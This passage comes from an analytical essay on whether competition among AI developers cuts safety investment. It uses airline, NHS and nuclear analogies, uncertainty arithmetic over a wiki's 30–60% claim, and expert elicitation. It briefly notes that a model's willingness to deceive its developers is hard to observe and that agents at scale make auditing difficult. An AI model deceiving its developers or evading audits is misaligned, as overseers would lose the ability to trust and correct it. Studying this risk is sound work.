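Rose's result is about profits, so it is evidence about competition only if competition reduced them. Rose says it is not a case for or against the 1978 deregulation of American airlines, which let them compete freely on fares and routes. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents fell 40%, from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 a year after it. Better aircraft and air traffic control could account for that, since flying had been getting safer for decades. Still, the article's author and a colleague looked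 for harm in fatality rates up to 1986 and found none. Weak airlines could cut corners even while the industry as a whole becomes safer.

For AI, this suggests looking at how much money a developer has as well as how many rivals it faces. A developer that is behind and running short of cash may be more dangerous than two rich, closely matched companies.

### One health service, two kinds of competition

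The British National Health Service (NHS) tried competition twice under different rules, with opposite results. In 1991 the government created an internal market in which hospitals competed for contracts, mainly on price. Buyers had little information about the quality of care. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that more competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients, a common measure of hospital quality.

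The design is strong because politicians changed the level of competition for their own reasons. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it (Propper, Burgess and Gossage 2003, an earlier version). These changes affected hospitals with many others within half an hour's drive far more than isolated ones. If competition affected quality, the gap in death rates between the two groups should have changed when the policy did. Other differences between cities and the countryside could explain a constant gap, but they are less likely to explain one that changes with the policy.

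The effect was probably modest. Other data from the same market suggest moving from a fairly uncompetitive area to a fairly competitive one raised the heart-attack death rate by about a fifth of its usual variation. Competition also shortened waiting times, which buyers could easily see. Hospitals seem to have improved the things they were judged on at the expense of other parts of care.

The government brought competition back in 2006, but this time it fixed the prices and let patients choose where to go, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. *Death by Market Power*, a study of this reform, reports that patients in areas where competition was more feasible were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, at no greater cost. The 1990s research had found that competition was harmful in the same health service, with many of the same hospitals, about a decade earlier.

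The two reforms differed in more than price. Patients in 2006 also had better information and the NHS had more money, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. But the contrast seriously weakens the case for applying a single percentage to competition in general.

### When competition does harm

Two conditions predict most of these results. Competition tends to reduce quality when being first brings most of the reward, and when the people choosing between competitors can't see quality.

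| Setting | Reward for being first | Who can see quality | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Large | Other scientists, after publication | Faster and lower-quality work |
| NHS hospitals in the 1990s | Small | Hardly anyone | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| NHS hospitals after 2006 | Small | Patients, to some extent | Fewer deaths |
| American nuclear plants | Small | Owners and a strict regulator | Better safety, or no change |

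Competition seems to be able to cause a shortfall if either the credit goes to whoever finishes first or quality is hidden. Biologists rushed to finish first for the credit, even though the database would publicly score their work. Hospitals in the 1990s weren't racing to finish first, but they could let hidden quality slip without losing contracts. This pattern is a reasonable guide, but it rests on only four settings.

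AI partly meets the condition about being first. Several developers sell similar models, and customers can usually switch if they prefer a rival's new release, so coming second still has considerable value. But Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars and need to keep producing better models to justify them. Some people in the industry also expect the first company with AI that can improve itself to gain a lead that nobody can close. Developers who believe this will act on it even if it is wrong, just as the biologists in the survey shortened their projects because they believed they had a rival.

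The condition that quality is hidden holds for some safety work but not the rest. Customers soon notice when a model leaks data or deletes files, so for these failures AI resembles the NHS after 2006. But nobody can easily see whether a model would deceive its developers if it had the chance. Mills adds that recent models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that thousands of semi-autonomous agents would make real-time auditing extremely difficult. The quality of work on preventing catastrophes is therefore hard to judge, much as the quality of heart-attack care was in the 1990s, while speed and capability, like waiting times, are easy to compare.

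The forces that protected safety at nuclear plants are weaker in AI. A faulty reactor may earn nothing for months, but a developer can often fix a flawed model while continuing to sell it. No AI regulator inspects developers as closely as American regulators inspect reactors. Mills notes that supporters of faster development point to civil and criminal liability, but Hausman considered liability inadequate for nuclear disasters even with a strict regulator.

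Hill and Stein add that rushing lowers quality only if quality comes from steady effort over time. Red-teaming fits that description well, since a team with two more months will usually find more problems. Interpretability may depend more on occasional breakthroughs, which two more months might not bring. If so, a race would harm testing most, and its effect on basic safety research would depend on whether developers keep funding it between releases.

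## How uncertain the estimates are

None of these studies gives a percentage for AI developers. The published range comes from the Longterm Wiki, a website about AI and the long-term future, which claims that racing cuts safety investment by 30 to 60 percent compared with coordinated scenarios. A table on the site breaks the claim down into three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Coordinated | Racing |
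|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, share of R&D budget | 20–40% | 10–25% |
| Interpretability, share of research staff | 15–25% | 5–15% |
| Red-teaming, time spent | 4–6 months | 1–3 months |

The wiki cites general sources for these numbers, and no public dataset seems to contain them. Data for the coordinated column couldn't exist yet, because the leading developers have never coordinated their safety spending. Company records could supply the numbers for the racing column, but developers don't publish the share of their research budgets that goes to alignment.

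Language models write the wiki's pages. Its creator calls the project early and experimental, and warns that a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude. A guess can still be about right, but people will repeat it, and someone who later asks a chatbot how much racing cuts safety spending may get the same range and mistake it for independent confirmation.

Staff counts suggest that the racing column's estimate for interpretability is too high. Olson found about 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees at four companies. If half of those employees do research, the column's estimate of 5 to 15% of research staff would mean 275 to 825 people on interpretability alone. Even the low end would leave only about 100 of Olson's 373 for alignment, red-teaming and all other safety work.

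The red-teaming row doesn't fit the reported cases well either. Some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, far below the racing range of one to three months. GPT-4's testers had six months, the top of the coordinated range, although developers had no agreement in force.

### Pairing the ranges

The wiki's reductions come from comparing the two ranges' low ends and then their high ends. For alignment, the low end falls from 20% to 10%, a 50% reduction, and the high end falls from 40% to 25%, a 37.5% reduction.

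If the two ranges vary independently, though, competition could cut alignment research by 75%, from 40% under coordination to 10% under racing, or increase it by a quarter, from 20% to 25%.

Interval arithmetic is the method for finding the extreme results that a set of ranges allows. For a shortfall, the two extremes are

largest = 1 − (lowest racing value ÷ highest coordinated value)

smallest = 1 − (highest racing value ÷ lowest coordinated value)

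| Kind of work | Low with low | High with high | Largest cut | Smallest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 50% | 37.5% | 75% | −25% (an increase) |
| Interpretability | 67% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Red-teaming | 75% | 50% | 83% | 25% |

Even the paired reductions range from 37.5% to 75%, so the headline range of 30% to 60% doesn't simply summarize the rows. Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because one measures money, another people and the third time. The first two rows may also overlap, because many researchers count interpretability as part of alignment.

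Pairing the two low estimates is reasonable if the same factor lowers both. A company that neglects safety while racing would probably also be near the bottom of the range under coordination, and a strict definition of alignment research would lower both figures. But if the ranges reflect uncertainty about what developers would do under an agreement, a low value in one column doesn't make a low value in the other more likely.

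The extremes from interval arithmetic are unlikely, since they require one value to be at the top of its range and the other at the bottom. If every value in each alignment range is equally likely and the two are independent, the median shortfall is 42%, with a 90% chance that it is between 2% and 67%. The chance that competition increases alignment research is then 1 in 24. So if the wiki's ranges are right, competition very probably reduces alignment research, but the reduction could be anywhere from trivial to two thirds.

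The wiki's creator has considered converting its best models to Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. That would be an improvement, because anyone writing a Squiggle program has to write down any link between two ranges, which readers can then dispute.

### A calculation with explicit ranges

A better estimate starts with two shares that have the same denominator, R&D compute. The observed share is 6%, Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026, with a 90% range of 4 to 9%. The coordinated baseline is set at 20%, with a 90% range of 10 to 40%, which covers most of the proposals in the earlier comparison of baselines. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times in ten, but both ranges here are assumptions.

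The middle estimate is simple:

D = 1 − 6/20 = 70%

Each uncertainty is easier to work with as a factor than as a number of percentage points. The observed share of 6% could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which gives a range of 4% to 9%. The baseline of 20% could be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of 10% to 40%.

A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits this kind of uncertainty. On that scale, doubling a number moves it as far as halving it does, and no value can fall below zero. An ordinary bell curve would put 4% and 8% at equal distances from 6%, and a wide enough one would allow negative spending.

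Multiplying the two factors gives too wide a range for the shortfall. The product is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the ratio of the two shares, whose central estimate is 0.3, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the shortfall anywhere from 10% to 90%. For the shortfall to be as low as 10%, the observed share would have to be at the top of its range and the baseline at the bottom. If the two are independent, the chance that the observed share is above 9% and the baseline is below 10% is 1 in 20 times 1 in 20, or 1 in 400.

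Statisticians instead convert the factors to logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and that of 2 is 0.693. Independent uncertainties then combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, where the combined uncertainty is the long side:

√(0.405² + 0.693²) = 0.803

Converting 0.803 back from a logarithm gives a factor of 2.23, so the ratio of the two shares is between 0.3 ÷ 2.23 = 0.13 and 0.3 × 2.23 = 0.67. Subtracting each from 1 gives a shortfall of 33% to 87%.

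Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, which contributes about three quarters of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is proportional to the squares of the triangle's sides. The squares are 0.164 for the observed share and 0.480 for the baseline.

Knowing the observed share exactly would still leave a 90% range of 40% to 85% for the shortfall, while knowing the baseline exactly would leave a range of 55% to 80%. Someone who wants a more precise estimate of the shortfall should therefore work on the baseline first, even though the compute logs are much easier to improve.

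With these inputs, there is about a 24% chance that the shortfall is between 30% and 60% and a 72% chance that it is larger. But the inputs favour a large shortfall. Many of the proposals behind the 20% are recommendations, and developers who coordinated to maximise their own profits might choose less. With a baseline of 10%, and a range of 5 to 20%, the same steps give quite different results:

| | Baseline of 20% (10–40%) | Baseline of 10% (5–20%) |
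|---|---|---|
| Median shortfall | 70% | 40% |
| 90% range | 33% to 87% | −34% to 73% |
| Chance that it is between 30% and 60% | 24% | 42% |
| Chance that competition raises the safety share | under 1% | 15% |

The wiki's range looks much better in the second column. Race models can't show which column is more accurate, because their results depend heavily on decisiveness.

The assumption that the two shares are independent also matters, though less. A broader definition of safety work or a general increase in concern about AI risk would raise both shares. If their logarithms had a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no connection and 1 means they move together exactly), the range with the 20% baseline would narrow to between 45% and 84%.

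### What more data can fix

Any estimate of a shortfall is uncertain because the observed share may be measured inaccurately, people disagree about what to measure, and we don't know what developers would do under an agreement. More data about current spending reduces only the measurement error.

If the whole 4 to 9% range for the observed share came from random week-to-week swings, averaging 52 independent weeks would narrow it to about 5.7 to 6.3%. The 90% range for the shortfall would still be 40% to 85%, almost exactly what it would be if the observed share were known perfectly.

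Averaging also doesn't remove an error that is the same every week. Dean and Larsen worry in particular about companies using outside computing power that their own logs miss, and about companies mislabelling capabilities work. They point out that either can happen without deliberate deception once a company starts managing its activities to suit the categories. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither. A company that mislabels the same large project for a year will publish 26 fortnightly reports with the same error, and the consistency may make the figure look more reliable than it is.

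Even with all the facts, two people can report different shares because they use different definitions. Epoch AI describes one such disagreement, over what to count in a developer's total computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing power. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing power. Epoch AI follows each company's treatment, but considers it debatable whether this capacity belongs in a developer's total, since the developer may be unable to move it to research.

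Two identical labs can report different safety shares if only one counts the chips in a partner's cloud. If each lab uses 4 units of compute for safety, 96 for other work on its own systems, and 20 to serve customers through the partner's cloud, the lab that counts the partner's chips reports 3.3% and the other reports 4%. Safety's share of R&D compute would be the same at both labs, which is a good reason to prefer R&D compute as the denominator.

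Dean and Larsen's mock disclosure similarly leaves open how to classify 2 points of compute that serve customers in exchanges the company later uses to improve its models. These are separate from the 19 points that only serve customers. Counting the 2 points as capabilities R&D lowers the share of R&D compute outside capabilities work from 5.9% to 5.7%.

These effects are small compared with the effect of how mixed work is counted. The invented lab in the section on compute had a safety share of 6.7% to 26.2%, depending on the definition. That range is far wider than the 4 to 9% allowed for errors in the observed share, and more logging would not narrow it.

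The shortfall is best calculated separately for each definition. In an earlier example, one lab's shortfall was 50% when only pure safety work counted and 27% when mixed work counted too. The average, about 39%, is correct under neither definition. A range of 27% to 50% would also mislead, because it would suggest that the true figure is somewhere in between and that further research could find it.

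Uncertainty about the counterfactual is the hardest to reduce, but researchers can find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time. Gan does this for a policy in which a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in development. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the policy lowers the chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. People who put the initial chance at 25% and people who put it at 75% could therefore support the same policy.

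In Gan's model, the regulator has to decide whether to take compute only from customers or from capability research as well. The danger level, which people argue about most, doesn't change the point at which the answer switches from one to the other. The answer can change with how much is lost through delay, how much safety researchers learn in the extra time, and how customers value the service.

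Gan also examines a lab that must commit to a fixed division of its compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Among the fixed divisions tested, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse unless safety work also makes models more capable. Capability spillover therefore complicates both the baseline and the measurement. These results are for a regulator with a chosen objective, so we can't use them to find the share that competing companies would agree to. However, the same kind of test would show which parts of an argument about that share need the most work.

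### Asking experts

Another way to estimate the baseline is expert elicitation, a structured method of asking people with relevant experience. An organiser defines the quantity precisely and asks each expert privately for a low, a middle and a high value. The experts then read one another's reasons and revise their answers before the organiser combines them. For a safety share, the most useful experts would be people who have allocated compute or staff inside an AI company, because they have seen which requests managers turn down when a rival releases a better model.

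For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on AI companies and grades them with the help of an independent review panel. A grade can't go into the shortfall formula, but a similar panel could estimate the share of R&D compute that each company would give to safety under a particular agreement.

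Such a panel would replace the assumed range of 10 to 40% with ranges that informed people had defended to one another. It could also reveal that its members were answering different questions. Suppose half expect a share of 9% because they imagine developers maximising joint profit, and half expect 33% because they imagine a law that requires it. The average is 21%, which nobody on the panel believes, so the organiser should report a separate answer for each scenario.

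Experts also tend to be overconfident. When people give 90% ranges for checkable facts, the ranges often contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. If the baseline range of 10 to 40% deserved only 60% confidence, the 90% range would be about 5 to 77%, and the shortfall would run from −23% to 93%.

Organisers can check experts for overconfidence by including test questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who do well. If a developer published its safety share regularly, experts could forecast the next figure. They could also forecast Anthropic's share during its six-week delay in pretraining, but those forecasts could be scored only if the company published the result. These tests would be useful, but experts who predict next month's spending well under competition may be no better than others at predicting it under a hypothetical agreement.

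Agreement among experts can also mislead. They read the same papers, and many will have seen the proposal to spend a third on safety, so twenty similar answers may be little better than one. The organiser can reduce this problem by asking for both shares before mentioning any published percentage. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. The people who know most about safety budgets often work for the developers, and may want to make their employer look generous or an antitrust exemption look worthwhile. A panel should include some people who have left the industry, though former employees can have grievances.

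Elicitation is worth trying despite these problems, because somebody has to choose a baseline anyway. A panel would give reasons that others could criticize, whereas a lone author often guesses without giving reasons.

### Reporting a shortfall

A reader needs six pieces of information to make sense of a claim that competition cuts safety investment by some percentage:

- The numerator: which activities count as safety, and what happens to work that also improves capabilities.
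- The denominator: R&D compute, all compute, research staff or another stated total.
- The date: the period that the observed figure covers, and which companies it includes.
- The baseline: the form of coordination, and whether the share is a prediction, an optimum or a recommendation.
- The range: how likely it is to contain the true value, who chose the inputs, and whether they vary independently.
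- The causal claim: how much of the gap the author blames on competition, and on what evidence.

For the wiki's claim, knowing the baseline would help most, because "coordinated scenarios" could mean anything from a speed limit to a pause.

From July 13 to July 20, 2026, safety research that didn't also advance capabilities used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute, with an assumed 90% range of 4 to 9%. The baseline is an assumed 20%, with a range of 10 to 40%, and rests largely on recommendations and illustrative scenarios. If both shares follow independent lognormal distributions, the shortfall from the baseline is 70%, with a 90% range of 33 to 87%. The calculation doesn't estimate how much of that shortfall competition causes.
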